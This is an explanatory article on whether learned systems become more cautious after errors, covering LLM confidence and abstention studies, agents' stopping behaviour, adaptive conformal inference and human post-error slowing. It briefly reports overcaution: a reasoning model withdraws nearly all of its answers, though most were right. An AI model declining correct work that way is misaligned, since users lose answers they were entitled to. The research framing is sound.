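# Whether learned systems become more cautious after errors

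## What it means for a learned system to become more cautious after an error

A learned system is one whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote by hand. Examples include spam filters, programs that recognise objects in photographs, robots that learn to walk by trial and error, and large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude). All of them make mistakes, and there is often evidence of a mistake while the system is still running, such as when a user complains, a test fails or the robot falls over.

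After a mistake, people often slow down, doubt themselves or leave the next decision to someone else. Psychologists call the slowing post-error slowing and measure it as the extra time a person takes on the trial after a mistake, compared with the trial after a correct response. To judge whether learned systems do anything comparable, we need to ask whether the system registers the error, whether it then acts more cautiously, and whether the added caution improves its results. The answers can differ for the same system, so the terms need care.

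### Where an error can leave its mark

Most modern learned systems are neural networks, which are formulas with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the desired ones and shifts the weights a little to reduce the difference. Once training ends, the weights usually stay fixed. A language model in use then takes in text, returns an answer and retains nothing for the next call, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*. A chatbot seems to remember a conversation only because the surrounding software feeds the earlier messages back in each time. The text a model receives in a call is its context.

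An error can affect later behaviour by three routes. Developers can collect failures and train the model further on them, which changes its weights. The record of a failed attempt can remain in the context and influence the next output without changing the weights. Code outside the model can also respond to the failure. Van Duijn and colleagues call the code around a language model its harness. It builds the prompts, runs the tools and tracks progress, and it can also enforce rules, such as requiring an agent (a language model that acts through tools) to stop searching after five useless results. Caution of that kind belongs to the model and harness together, because the same model may keep searching without the rule.

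### What counts as caution

Caution, as a property of a machine, has to be something that an observer can measure, and it can take four forms.

- **Lower confidence.** A language model can state a probability of being right in words or numbers, which researchers call verbalized confidence. They can also compute an implicit confidence from the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words. According to Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, implicit measures generally separate right answers from wrong ones better than verbalized confidence does, so a change in one need not show up in the other.
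- **Wider predictions.** A weather program that forecast 18 to 22 degrees now forecasts 15 to 25. Statisticians call such a range, or a list of possible answers, a prediction set, and a rule named adaptive conformal inference widens it after every miss and narrows it after every hit.
- **Longer deliberation.** A person takes more time. A reasoning model, which is a language model trained to write out a long working before it answers, writes a longer one.
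- **Abstention and asking for help.** Abstention means declining to answer or act. Handing the task to a person or a stronger system belongs here too.

Becoming more cautious after an error is different from correcting it. A coding assistant that repairs a program after it fails a test has corrected an error, but if it submits its next program with the same confidence and after the same checks, it has not become more cautious. A system could also become more cautious without correcting its error, for example by declining the next three tasks and never repairing the one it got wrong. The research literature often blurs this distinction. In their review *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) note that researchers often use "metacognition", psychologists' term for monitoring and regulating one's own thinking, to mean reflecting on an output and then revising it, so a result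 published under that heading may concern only correction.

### Calibration and discrimination

Whether lower confidence is an improvement depends on how often the system is right. Calibration is the match between confidence and success rate. In a well-calibrated system, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. A system that expects to be right on 90% of its answers but is right on 70% is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. It is usually measured by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A system can discriminate better than chance and still be overconfident. Steyvers and Peters show that GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, had an AUROC of 0.778 on multiple-choice questions,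 but its confidence was higher than its accuracy.

Suppose the overconfident system stated 90% confidence on every answer, and after a run of errors it states 70% on every answer instead. Its calibration is now perfect, but its AUROC is still 0.5, so nobody could use its confidence to decide which answers to check. Any adjustment that lowers confidence but keeps the answers in the same order will leave the AUROC unchanged. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) note in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that this is true of temperature scaling, a standard correction that improves calibration by dividing a model's raw scores by a constant. Similarly, an error that makes a system doubt every answer equally can correct its overconfidence without making it better at telling good answers from bad.

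### Monitoring and control

The psychologists Nelson and Narens published a framework in 1990 that distinguishes monitoring, which is registering that something is wrong, from control, which is changing behaviour because of it. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) applied this distinction to 20 language models. Monitoring depends on an error signal, which may be outside feedback, a later outcome or the system's own check. Control can fail even when the signal is clear, and it can operate without a signal, as when a system withdraws nearly all its answers, good and bad.

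Agents can recognize that a tool is failing and still keep using it, as Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) found in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*. They gave agents a search tool that returned paragraphs about unrelated questions, and had them label the latest result as useful or useless in a separate copy of the conversation, so that labeling did not affect the run. The agents whose labels were recorded marked 97–100% of the failing tool's results as useless. Yet after five such labels in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions. This gap may not be a fixed property of language models, since four of the seven were open models with only 7 to 32 billion weights, and Claude Sonnet 5 did partly stop in response to the evidence without being prompted to. Still, the result fits the wider literature, in which van Duijn and colleagues judge the evidence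 for control in language models "even thinner" than the evidence for monitoring.

### Three time scales

A system can become more cautious while writing a single answer. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes a junior agent that writes an answer step by step and may hand the question to a senior agent at any point. After each step, the junior agent updates the probability that its finished answer will be right, using evidence such as how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words. The relation between this spread and the probability of a right answer must be fitted on past data, because a model can be confidently wrong.

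Caution can also build up across attempts in one session. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that lacks something its task requires and can either search for it or ask a person. Let β be the probability that the missing item can be found by searching, and α the probability that a single search finds it if it can be found. The next search succeeds with probability αβ. After a failure, β falls to β(1 − α)/(1 − αβ). If α and β both start at 0.5, the next search has a 25% chance of success at first, 17% after one failure, and 10% after two. At some point asking becomes the better choice, even if every search takes the same effort.

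Finally, caution can develop across sessions, through retraining. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) describes ten models whose verbalized confidence was essentially uncorrelated with accuracy. Training the models to predict their own success substantially improved these confidence reports on all five datasets. The models learned from a large record of right and wrong answers rather than from one recent mistake, and what they learned stays in the weights. A harness can carry a single failure into a later session without training, by saving a note about it and placing the note in the new context.

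### When an error should change the decision

More caution is not always better, and a short calculation shows where the line lies. Let a success bring a gain b, a failure a loss c, and declining nothing. If the probability of success is p, acting is worth pb − (1 − p)c on average. That exceeds zero exactly when

p > c/(b + c).

The threshold is 0.5 when the gain from a success equals the loss from a failure, 0.75 when the loss is three times the gain, and 0.9 when it is nine times the gain.

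The same rule turns up under several names. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, present the medical version, due to Pauker and Kassirer: treat a patient if the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating the sick and H the net harm of treating the healthy. With B as the gain and H as the loss, this is the formula above. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes it for testing language models: state a confidence threshold t in the instructions, give one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know", and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. (At t = 0.75 that penalty is 3; the preprint misprints it as 2.)

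If declining has its own value d, the threshold becomes (c + d)/(b + c). A competent colleague who can take over makes d positive, which raises the threshold. A harmful delay makes d negative, which lowers it. Some losses can't be given a value. *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (Fareed, 2026) builds a rule of this type into the software around a model, but exempts such losses from it. Before an agent runs a step early on a guess, the software must rule out effects that nobody can undo, such as a sent email, whatever the expected value.

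The rule still needs a value for p, and this is where errors come in. A common way to represent an uncertain success rate is the Beta distribution, written Beta(α, β), with α and β now standing for counts. It behaves as though the system had already seen α successes and β failures, and its mean is α/(α + β). Each new success adds one to α and each new failure adds one to β. Take a system that starts at Beta(8, 2), with a mean of 0.80, and then fails three times, with a gain of b = 1 for every success:

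| Failures so far | Mean success rate | Average value of acting if c = 1 | Average value of acting if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8/10 = 0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 |
| 1 | 8/11 ≈ 0.73 | +0.45 | −0.09 |
| 2 | 8/12 ≈ 0.67 | +0.33 | −0.33 |
| 3 | 8/13 ≈ 0.62 | +0.23 | −0.54 |

After three failures, the system's confidence is 0.62. If the penalty for a failure is 1, the threshold for acting is 0.5, so the system should still act. If the penalty is 3, the threshold is 0.75, and the system should have declined after the first failure. Its confidence fell by the same amount in both cases, and only the size of the penalty determined whether its behaviour should change. A system that keeps acting after three errors may therefore still have taken them into account.

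How much an error should change the system's estimate of its success rate also depends on how much evidence came before. Beta(80, 20) has the same mean of 0.80, but three failures lower it only to 80/103, or about 0.78, so the system should keep acting even at the higher stakes. This arithmetic assumes that all attempts are equally hard and that the success rate does not drift. The system also needs a way to estimate that rate, which the threshold does not provide. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* that a scoring rule of this kind provides an incentive, but the model may still lack an accurate estimate of its probability of success.

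### What a fair test needs

A drop in confidence after an error means little on its own, because the context also grows, the budget runs down and the tasks may get harder as a session goes on. The natural comparison is behaviour after a success at the same point. Zhang and colleagues originally measured the rate of stopping after four or five failed searches minus the rate after one or two, but a simulated agent that decided when to stop based only on the step number scored +0.5 on this measure. They therefore compared histories at the same step, one in which the agent had labelled every result useless and one in which it had labelled an earlier result useful and the latest one useless. The simulated agent would score zero on this comparison. The open models scored between −0.11 and −0.02 when they could choose when to stop, and between +0.33 and +0.37 when the harness forced an answer after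 five useless results.

Experiments also need to control for difficulty. Errors are more frequent on hard tasks, and hard tasks tend to come in clusters, so a system may seem to be reacting to its last error when it is only responding to the next question. Kumaran and colleagues faced a version of this problem in their study of abstention. They ran GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 20 times on each question with the answer options in varying positions, used the share of correct runs as a measure of the question's difficulty, and included it alongside confidence in their statistical model. Language models also allow a cleaner design that is impossible with people. Because the model retains nothing between calls, an experimenter can give it the identical next task twice, once after a failure and once after a success.

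The system must also be cautious on the tasks it would fail. Suppose a system would get 70 of 100 tasks right, gaining 1 point for each success and losing 3 for each failure. Attempting everything scores 70 − 90 = −20. If errors lead the system to decline 30 tasks at random, it keeps about 49 successes and 21 failures and scores about −14. If 25 of the 30 are tasks it would have failed, it scores 65 − 15 = +50. If each failure loses only 1 point, declining at random lowers the score from 40 to about 28. For this reason, Terven and colleagues report both coverage, the share of questions a system answers, and selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong.

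Cacioli measures selectivity more directly. After each answer, the model can keep or withdraw it, and the "withdraw delta" is the withdrawal rate on wrong answers minus the rate on right ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged +39.4 percentage points. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91–99% of its answers although almost all of them were right, so its caution was nearly useless. Cacioli posed every question in isolation, so these figures measure how selectively a model withdraws answers, not how it responds to a previous mistake.

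Wording alone can also change how often a model abstains. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open language models under a stated threshold of 0.75. A line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points. An experimenter who tells a model in one message that it failed and that it may decline has therefore changed two things at once, so the message after a success has to offer the same option.

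## Theory: rules that raise caution after every miss

Some learned systems become more cautious after an error because they follow a rule that a statistician wrote. The best-known such rule is adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which adjusts the width of prediction sets through a single number. It runs outside the model, so it works with almost any predictive model. Researchers have applied rules like this to robots and language models, and the same mathematics applies to weather forecasts. The rule needs feedback after each round on whether the last set contained the true answer.

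### Split conformal prediction

ACI builds on split conformal prediction, a method for turning single guesses into ranges. Suppose a model forecasts tomorrow's temperature. Its developers hold back 99 days of data from training, run the model on those days and record how far off each forecast was. If the 90th smallest error is 2 degrees, they publish each new forecast as the model's guess plus or minus 2 degrees.

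This range has a 90% chance of containing the true temperature if the new day is exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that every ordering of the 100 days is equally likely. The new day's error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, and the range misses only if that error is among the ten largest. This holds even for a poor model, because its larger errors widen the range enough to keep coverage at 90%.

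The method also works for categories. A developer can score each possible label of a photograph by one minus the probability the model gives it, find the cutoff from past scores in the same way, and put every label that scores below the cutoff into the set.

Exchangeability often fails in practice because seasons change, markets crash and new users arrive. A cutoff set using data from calm months will be too low in turbulent ones, and split conformal prediction has no step to correct it.

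### The ACI update

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, add that step. Let α now stand for the target miss rate and α(t) for the working miss rate in round t. The cutoff in round t is the value that a share 1 − α(t) of the recorded errors do not exceed, so a lower α(t) gives a wider set. Let err(t) be 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 if it contained it. After each round, the rule computes

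α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)),

where γ is a positive number called the step size.

Gibbs and Candès used α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005 in their experiments, so a miss lowers α(t) by 0.005 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0005. Nine hits therefore undo one miss, and α(t) stays level on average exactly when one round in ten is a miss.

A single miss moves the cutoff only slightly. If the record holds 1,250 past errors and α(t) starts at 0.1, one miss moves the cutoff from the 1,125th smallest error to the 1,131st. Repeated misses add up, and after 23 in a row α(t) has fallen to −0.0035. A negative α(t) would require the cutoff to cover more than 100% of past errors, which is impossible, so the rule issues an infinite set, one that contains every possible answer.

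### Why the long-run miss rate reaches the target

The proof has two steps. The first shows that α(t) always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and it relies on the infinite set. If α(t) is below 0, the set contains everything, so the round must be a hit and α(t) rises. If α(t) is above 1, the set is empty, so the round must be a miss and α(t) falls. Each update moves α(t) by less than γ, so α(t) can't go further than γ outside the range from 0 to 1.

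The second step adds up all the updates from round 1 to round T. The total change in α(t) is γ times the sum of the terms α − err(t), which rearranges to

(average of err(t)) − α = (α(1) − α(T+1)) / (γT).

The first step bounds the numerator, while the denominator grows with T, so the gap between the actual miss rate and the target shrinks towards zero. When α(t) starts at 0.1, the numerator is at most 0.9 + 0.005 = 0.905 in size. Dividing by 0.005T gives a gap of at most 181/T. After 1,000 rounds, the miss rate could still be as high as 28.1%. After 10,000 rounds, it must lie between 8.2% and 11.8%.

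This argument holds even if an adversary chooses the data and the model guesses at random. The proof uses only the facts that a set containing everything never misses and that an empty set always misses.

Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on stock volatility, measured as the square of a day's relative price change. A standard forecasting model, refitted each day to the last 1,250 trading days, supplied the point predictions. They compared ACI with a version that kept α(t) at 0.1, and tracked the share of hits in a moving 500-day window. On the four stocks in their main plots, the constant version's share of hits strayed far from 90%, for instance on the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. ACI's share fluctuated no more than it would if misses were independent random events with a 10% probability. They picked those four stocks out of twelve because the constant version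 clearly failed on them, so the plots exaggerate the typical benefit, though ACI also performed well on the other eight.

ACI's coverage in the test also depended on how Gibbs and Candès measured error. They had divided each error by the volatility the model predicted, which made errors from calm and turbulent periods comparable. When they used the raw errors instead, coverage swung much more widely around 90%.

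### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee applies to the average miss rate over time. A forecaster with a 10% miss rate over ten years may have missed half the time during one bad month, which could be when accuracy mattered. The guarantee also does not limit how wide the sets are. A rule that issued an infinite set in nine rounds out of ten and an empty set in the tenth would have a miss rate of exactly 10%, but its predictions would be uninformative.

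Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026) used this loophole in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*. To check whether the feedback was reliable, they needed some rounds whose outcome was certain. They reserved 50 rounds, used the full set in the first 45 and the empty set in the last 5, and so met the 90% target without making any informative predictions.

ACI can show a milder version of the same behaviour. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès (2023) discuss a criticism they credit to Bastani and colleagues, that α(t) may swing between values well above and well below the ideal one, so that sets that are too wide and sets that are too narrow cancel out in the average. The rule would then keep correcting its last mistake without ever settling on the right width.

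The update also does not help the system distinguish hard cases from easy ones, since a miss lowers α(t) by the same amount whichever kind comes next. The sets can still differ in width from case to case, as they did when Gibbs and Candès scaled the errors by predicted volatility, but the information about which cases are hard comes from the model and the measure of error.

### How strongly to react

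The step size γ determines how much one error counts. With γ = 0.1 instead of 0.005, a miss lowers α(t) by 0.09, so two misses in a row take it from 0.1 to −0.08 and trigger an infinite set. It then takes eight hits to bring α(t) back to zero. The bound on the long-run miss rate improves from 181/T to 10/T, since the numerator is now 0.9 + 0.1 and the divisor 0.1. The larger step size therefore gives a better guarantee even though α(t) changes more sharply after each error, which is another reason not to judge a rule by its guarantee alone.

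A second result by Gibbs and Candès captures the trade-off more fairly, by asking how far the chance of a miss in a single round tends to be from the target. It assumes a simplified environment that changes at random and a fixed record of past errors. Let D be the average amount by which the ideal working miss rate changes from one round to the next. The bound on the squared gap has one term that grows with D/γ, the cost of reacting too slowly, and another that grows with γ, the cost of instability. The sum is smallest at

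γ = √(2D).

By this formula, a step size of 0.005 suits an environment in which the ideal rate moves by 0.0000125 per round. If the rate moves sixteen times as fast, the best step size is four times as large, or 0.02. The formula is only a guide, since nobody knows D in advance. Gibbs and Candès chose 0.005 because it kept α(t) fairly stable while still letting it adapt to the shifts in their data.

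Their 2023 paper removes the need to choose a single step size. The ACI update is a step of gradient descent, the standard method of reducing a loss by small adjustments. The loss compares α(t) with the value that would have produced the smallest set containing the true answer. With a target of 0.1, each unit by which the set was too narrow adds nine times as much to the loss as a unit by which it was too wide, the same ratio that makes 0.9 the threshold for acting. The new method runs several copies of ACI side by side, each with its own step size, and in each round picks one at random, favouring those with low recent losses. An earlier method by Zaffran and colleagues gave old and recent losses similar importance, so it could be slow to switch to a larger step after a long quiet period.

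Reacting to errors makes forecast ranges worse when the errors carry no information about later ones. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, El Halabi and Brandt (2026) simulated independent forecast errors, so a large error today did not help predict tomorrow's. They used the interval score, where lower is better. For a target miss rate of 10%, it is the width of the range plus, for each miss, 20 times the distance by which the range missed. As the step size rose from 0.001 to 0.128, the score worsened from about 4.15 to 4.43, or 7%. Coverage did not improve, and at the largest step it fell below 89%.

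Results differed in another set of simulations, where each error resembled the one before it. When the correlation between neighbouring errors was 0.99, feedback was prompt and the step size was suitable, the score fell to about 2.3, although part of that improvement came from ranges that covered only 83–86% of outcomes instead of the target 90%. At a correlation of 0.95, the score still beat the baseline for independent errors, and coverage stayed close to the target. More caution after a miss therefore helps to the extent that one error makes another more likely.

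### When the news of an error arrives late

The original rule assumes that each outcome is known before the next set is due. Many forecasts are for more than one step ahead, and in 2021 Gibbs and Candès listed delayed outcomes as an open problem. El Halabi and Brandt analyzed the case where the delay is a fixed number of steps, τ.

Take a forecaster who always predicts five days ahead, so that τ = 5. When the outcome for day 1 arrives, the forecasts for days 2 to 5 are already out. The first forecast that can benefit is the one for day 6:

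α(6) = α(1) + γ(α − err(1)).

Likewise, the outcome for day 2 affects day 7, and the outcome for day 6 affects day 11. The rule has split into five separate sequences. One covers days 1, 6, 11 and 16, the next covers days 2, 7, 12 and 17, and so on. Each behaves like an ordinary ACI rule updated every fifth day and does not respond to misses in the other four.

A delay therefore does more than postpone caution. Suppose conditions suddenly change and every forecast from day 1 onwards misses. With the usual values of α and γ, the working miss rate develops as follows:

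| Day | α(t) with prompt feedback | α(t) with a delay of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | 0.1000 |
| 2 | 0.0955 | 0.1000 |
| 5 | 0.0820 | 0.1000 |
| 6 | 0.0775 | 0.0955 |
| 10 | 0.0595 | 0.0955 |
| 11 | 0.0550 | 0.0910 |

The four misses on days 2 to 5 do not raise caution on day 6, even though they are further signs of the same problem. If the misses continued, the first infinite set would come on day 24 with prompt feedback and on day 116 with the delay.

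The long-run guarantee still holds, because it applies within each sequence, but the bound grows in proportion to the delay. With the usual values it becomes 181τ/T, or 905/T for a delay of five. For a delay of 40 steps over the 7,000 rounds of a typical simulation by El Halabi and Brandt, the bound exceeds 1, so it is uninformative. Actual performance can be far better than this worst case. With independent errors and a moderate step size, coverage stayed at 89% or more for every delay up to 40.

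Splitting into sequences is optional. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (Wang and Simeone, 2026) describes a version with one shared threshold, which moves whenever a report arrives, whichever round it concerns, so all misses count towards the same total. For scores between 0 and 1, a step size of 0.005 and the delay in the example, its worst-case bound is 205/T instead of 905/T. However, reports of old misses keep arriving after the sets have become wide enough, and each one widens them further. No design can widen a set in response to a miss before someone reports it.

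### The delay-to-memory ratio

Whether a delay matters depends on how long the conditions behind an error last. A ten-day delay matters more if forecast errors are unrelated after two days than if they stay similar for months. El Halabi and Brandt measure this with the ratio r = τ/L, where τ is the delay and L is the memory of the process, defined as the number of steps after which the correlation between errors has fallen to about 37% of its starting value. If the correlation between neighbouring errors is 0.95, L is about 19.5 steps, so a delay of 5 steps gives r ≈ 0.26 and a delay of 40 gives r ≈ 2.1.

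They tested whether this ratio predicts performance better than the delay does. For each kind of simulated process, they plotted the interval scores at different levels of persistence against the delay τ and then against the ratio r, and measured how much the scores varied at similar values of each. Using r reduced this scatter by 79% when the errors themselves were correlated and by 46% when only their size was, as in a market with calm and turbulent spells. The reduction was only 9–27% when the process jumped at random between two regimes, so the ratio summarizes performance well under gradual drift but poorly under sudden switches.

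For correlated errors with r below about 1, large step sizes worked best and the scores mostly beat those for independent errors. Near r = 1, the best step size dropped sharply, often to the smallest value tested, and the advantage disappeared. By the time feedback about an error arrives, the circumstances that produced it have largely passed, so a strong reaction only adds noise. The theoretical bound, by contrast, generally favours a larger step as the delay grows, because D in the formula γ = √(2D) becomes the change over τ rounds when feedback is delayed. The simulations are the better guide to forecast quality, since the bound covers only the chance of a miss, not width.

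Information about current conditions also goes out of date. El Halabi and Brandt gave the forecaster the exact present volatility and let it scale the ranges to match. This generally improved the score when r was below 1, but in the most persistent process it worsened the score once r reached about 1, and worsened it more at about 3. Scaling by the volatility on the target day, which no real forecaster could know, still improved the score by about 20% at r ≈ 3. After a long delay, a forecaster needs a prediction of future conditions, and past errors alone are a poor substitute.

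After sudden, lasting changes, longer delays made the drop in coverage deeper but did not reliably make it longer. After a large jump in the average error, coverage took 131 steps to recover at a delay of 5 and 114 at a delay of 40, perhaps because El Halabi and Brandt chose the step size separately for each delay and the longest delays got larger step sizes. They also found that caution outlasted the volatility that caused it. When the spread of the errors returned to normal, the ranges stayed too wide for a while and covered more than 90% of outcomes.

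### Correcting the record of past errors

Caution lingers partly because of α(t) and partly because the cutoff comes from a record of past errors. After conditions change, much of that record consists of errors that an outdated model made under the old conditions. ACI adjusts which error in the record serves as the cutoff but does not revise the errors themselves.

In *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, Jun and Ohn (2026) revise past errors. Whenever a new outcome arrives, their method updates the model and recomputes every error in a recent window, as if the current model had made those predictions. To keep the comparison fair, it computes each error with a model fitted without that data point. Refitting the model once per data point would be very slow, but for some types of model the method can get the same result by dividing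 the ordinary error by one minus the data point's weight in its own prediction.

In one simulation, the relation between inputs and outcomes changed abruptly after 250 rounds. Ordinary ACI, with the same type of model, covered 95.5% of outcomes with an average width of 4.13. The retrospective version covered 90.5%, closer to the 90% target, with an average width of 2.89, which is 30% narrower. In a second simulation, its ranges were 19% narrower. On real data about crime rates, electricity prices and the share price of the insurer AIG around the 2008 crisis, the retrospective version's coverage stayed nearly constant, while the ordinary versions' coverage dropped sharply and then recovered.

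These comparisons show that ACI can be too cautious after a change as well as too slow. Large errors from the old conditions stay in the record and inflate the ranges long after the model has adapted. However, the remedy is limited to models with a convenient formula, such as kernel ridge regression, which predicts from a weighted combination of past outcomes. The computation for each update also grows with the square of the window length, and the results depend heavily on the window, which the user must choose in advance.

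### When the reports are wrong

Every guarantee so far assumes that a reported miss was a real one. But sensors fail, human annotators make mistakes, and an automatic grader may misjudge a language model's answer. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone studied what happens when reports are sometimes the opposite of the truth.

One might expect random mistakes to cancel out, but they make the rule too cautious. At a 10% miss rate there are nine hits for every miss, so random flips turn far more hits into reported misses than the reverse. The rule keeps widening its sets until the reported miss rate is 10%. If each report is wrong with probability p and the true miss rate is m, the reported rate is m(1 − p) + (1 − m)p. Setting this equal to α gives

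m = (α − p)/(1 − 2p).

If 5% of reports are wrong, the true miss rate settles at about 5.6% instead of 10%. If 10% are wrong, the true miss rate has to be zero, which only a set containing everything can ensure. If more than 10% are wrong, even that set receives too many false reports of a miss, and the threshold keeps rising without limit.

An experiment with photographs from 100 classes showed this pattern. As reports became less reliable, coverage rose from 90% towards 100% and the average set grew towards all 100 classes. If users instead reported only half of the misses and never reported a false one, the rule would become overconfident, settling at a reported miss rate of 10% and a true miss rate of 20%.

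Wang and colleagues propose two repairs. The first discards any report that cannot be true, such as a miss when the set contained every answer. This keeps the threshold bounded, but the sets remain too large. The second repair uses the reserved rounds with full and empty sets to estimate p, the fraction of reports that are wrong. In effect, it then replaces each report, coded as 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, with (report − p)/(1 − 2p), which equals the truth on average. In the experiment with photographs, this kept coverage close to 90% at every error rate tested, with much smaller sets.

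When wrong reports come in long runs, as with a faulty sensor, the method keeps its estimate current by checking the feedback at intervals, and it treats the feedback's state as unchanged between checks. More frequent checks keep the correction up to date but use more rounds on uninformative sets, so the average set is smallest at an intermediate interval. That interval can be longer when the fault comes and goes more slowly.

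### When nobody can follow every case

Finding out whether a prediction was right often takes effort. A hospital can follow only so many patients, and a company can send only so many answers to human annotators at once. Wang and Simeone study a system that can track at most K open cases. It loses the outcome of any case it drops before the result comes in.

A policy that follows only the K most recent cases fails badly when delays are long. In a test on medical images, the task was to mark tumour pixels while missing no more than 10% of them on average. Results arrived after 32 rounds on average, and the policy received a result only if it came within K − 1 rounds. With K = 1, it missed nearly all tumour pixels throughout the run of 2,151 images because it received almost no error reports. It reached the target only when K was at least 8.

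Wang and Simeone instead choose at random which cases to follow and for how long, so that even slow outcomes have some chance of being observed. They then weight each observed outcome to make up for those that were lost. If a case with a given delay had a one-in-five chance of remaining under observation, its outcome moves the threshold five times as far. The method also saves capacity by not following up full or empty sets, whose outcome is certain.

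Limited capacity slows learning. With unlimited capacity, the gap between the actual and the target error rate shrinks in proportion to d/T, where d is the longest possible delay and T is the number of rounds. With capacity for K cases, the bound on this gap shrinks in proportion to (d/T) raised to the power K/(K + 1). For a delay of 100 and 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, the bound is 0.01 with unlimited capacity, 0.1 for K = 1 and 0.025 for K = 4. Capacity for a few cases recovers most of the speed, because the capacity needed to match the unlimited rate grows only with the logarithm of T/d. On the tumour images, the method came closer to the target as K grew, and at K = 32 its best version produced sets as small as those of the unlimited rule. With less capacity the sets were generally larger, so scarce feedback made the method more cautious than the task required.

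Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, study the extreme case of this shortage. In each round their system either issues a prediction set or asks for the correct answer, never both, so it gets no feedback on any of its own errors. This happens when a program handles most cases alone and passes the rest to a person. The person's answers become available, but nobody checks the cases the program handled itself.

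The system can still learn how cautious to be, but only from randomly chosen rounds in which it asks for the answer. In those rounds, it works out how each of a range of cutoffs would have performed and gives more weight to those that would have produced a small set containing the answer. Over T rounds, it needs to ask in a fraction of about T^(−1/3), which is 10% of 1,000 rounds or 1% of a million. Its expected coverage falls short of the chosen level by an amount that shrinks at the same rate, even though every request for the answer counts as a miss. Skalse and colleagues also prove that choosing more cleverly when to ask cannot improve this guarantee when the data may be adversarial.

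## Experiments on people and monkeys: slowing down after a mistake

Gibbs and Candès designed adaptive conformal inference to widen its predictions after a miss, but psychologists have to infer from behaviour what an error changes in people. In 1966 the psychologist Patrick Rabbitt reported that people who had just made a mistake in a rapid choice task took longer over their next response. For decades most researchers interpreted this post-error slowing as caution, with people waiting for more evidence before answering. Later experiments only partly support that interpretation, because an error also makes people worse at the task for a while.

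### How to measure the slowing

Dutilh, van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues (2012), in *How to measure post-error slowing*, surveyed the 14 papers on the effect that had more than 100 citations. Nine used the traditional measure, which compares the average response time after errors with the average after correct responses, and three used a variant with the same flaw.

The traditional measure is flawed because attention drifts during an experiment. Suppose a person works through 200 trials and never slows down after an error. In the first half the person is alert, takes 500 milliseconds per trial and makes 5 errors. In the second half the person is tired, takes 600 milliseconds per trial and makes 20 errors. Of the 25 trials that follow an error, 20 come from the slow half, so they average 580 milliseconds. The 175 trials that follow a correct response average about 546. The traditional measure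 therefore gives 34 milliseconds of slowing, even though the errors caused none.

Drift can also hide real slowing. If people grow careless instead of tired, they respond faster and make more errors later in the session, so most trials after an error come from the fast part. Dutilh and colleagues simulated this case with a built-in slowing effect that measured 34 milliseconds when carefulness was constant. When carefulness declined steadily, the traditional measure gave only 6 milliseconds.

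Their remedy is to compare the trials just before and just after each error, so that both come from the same part of the session. They illustrated it with two elderly participants picked from a larger study. For one, the traditional measure showed 90 milliseconds of slowing and the matched comparison showed none. For the other, the traditional measure showed 25 milliseconds and the matched comparison showed 88.

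The matched comparison has its own bias. People tend to speed up just before an error, and Pfister argues in a paper subtitled *The case of pre-error speeding* that the comparison counts this speeding as part of the slowing. According to Derrfuss, Danielmeier and colleagues (2021), in *Unbiased post-error slowing in interference tasks*, both measures can be biased when the task includes distracting information. The size of the effect is therefore hard to compare across studies.

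### Two ways to become slower

Response times alone do not show why a person slows down. To separate the possible causes, many researchers use the drift-diffusion model, a mathematical description of a choice between two options. For example, a person might judge whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right. The person gets a little noisy evidence at each moment, which the model adds to a running total that starts at zero. The person answers "right" when the total reaches a threshold B and "left" when it reaches −B. The response time also includes the time needed to see the dots and to move a finger or the eyes.

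Let v be the average rate at which evidence for the correct answer builds up, with the noise fixed at a standard deviation of 1 per unit of time. In the simplest version of the model,

probability of a correct answer = 1/(1 + e^(−2vB)),

mean decision time = (B/v) × tanh(vB),

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. A higher threshold represents caution, because the person demands more evidence. A lower rate represents impairment, because the person gets less out of each moment. Both make responses slower, but they have opposite effects on accuracy:

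| Change after an error | v | B | Correct answers | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Higher threshold | 1 | 1.25 | 92% | 1.06 |
| Slower accumulation | 0.8 | 1 | 83% | 0.83 |
| Both | 0.8 | 1.25 | 88% | 1.19 |

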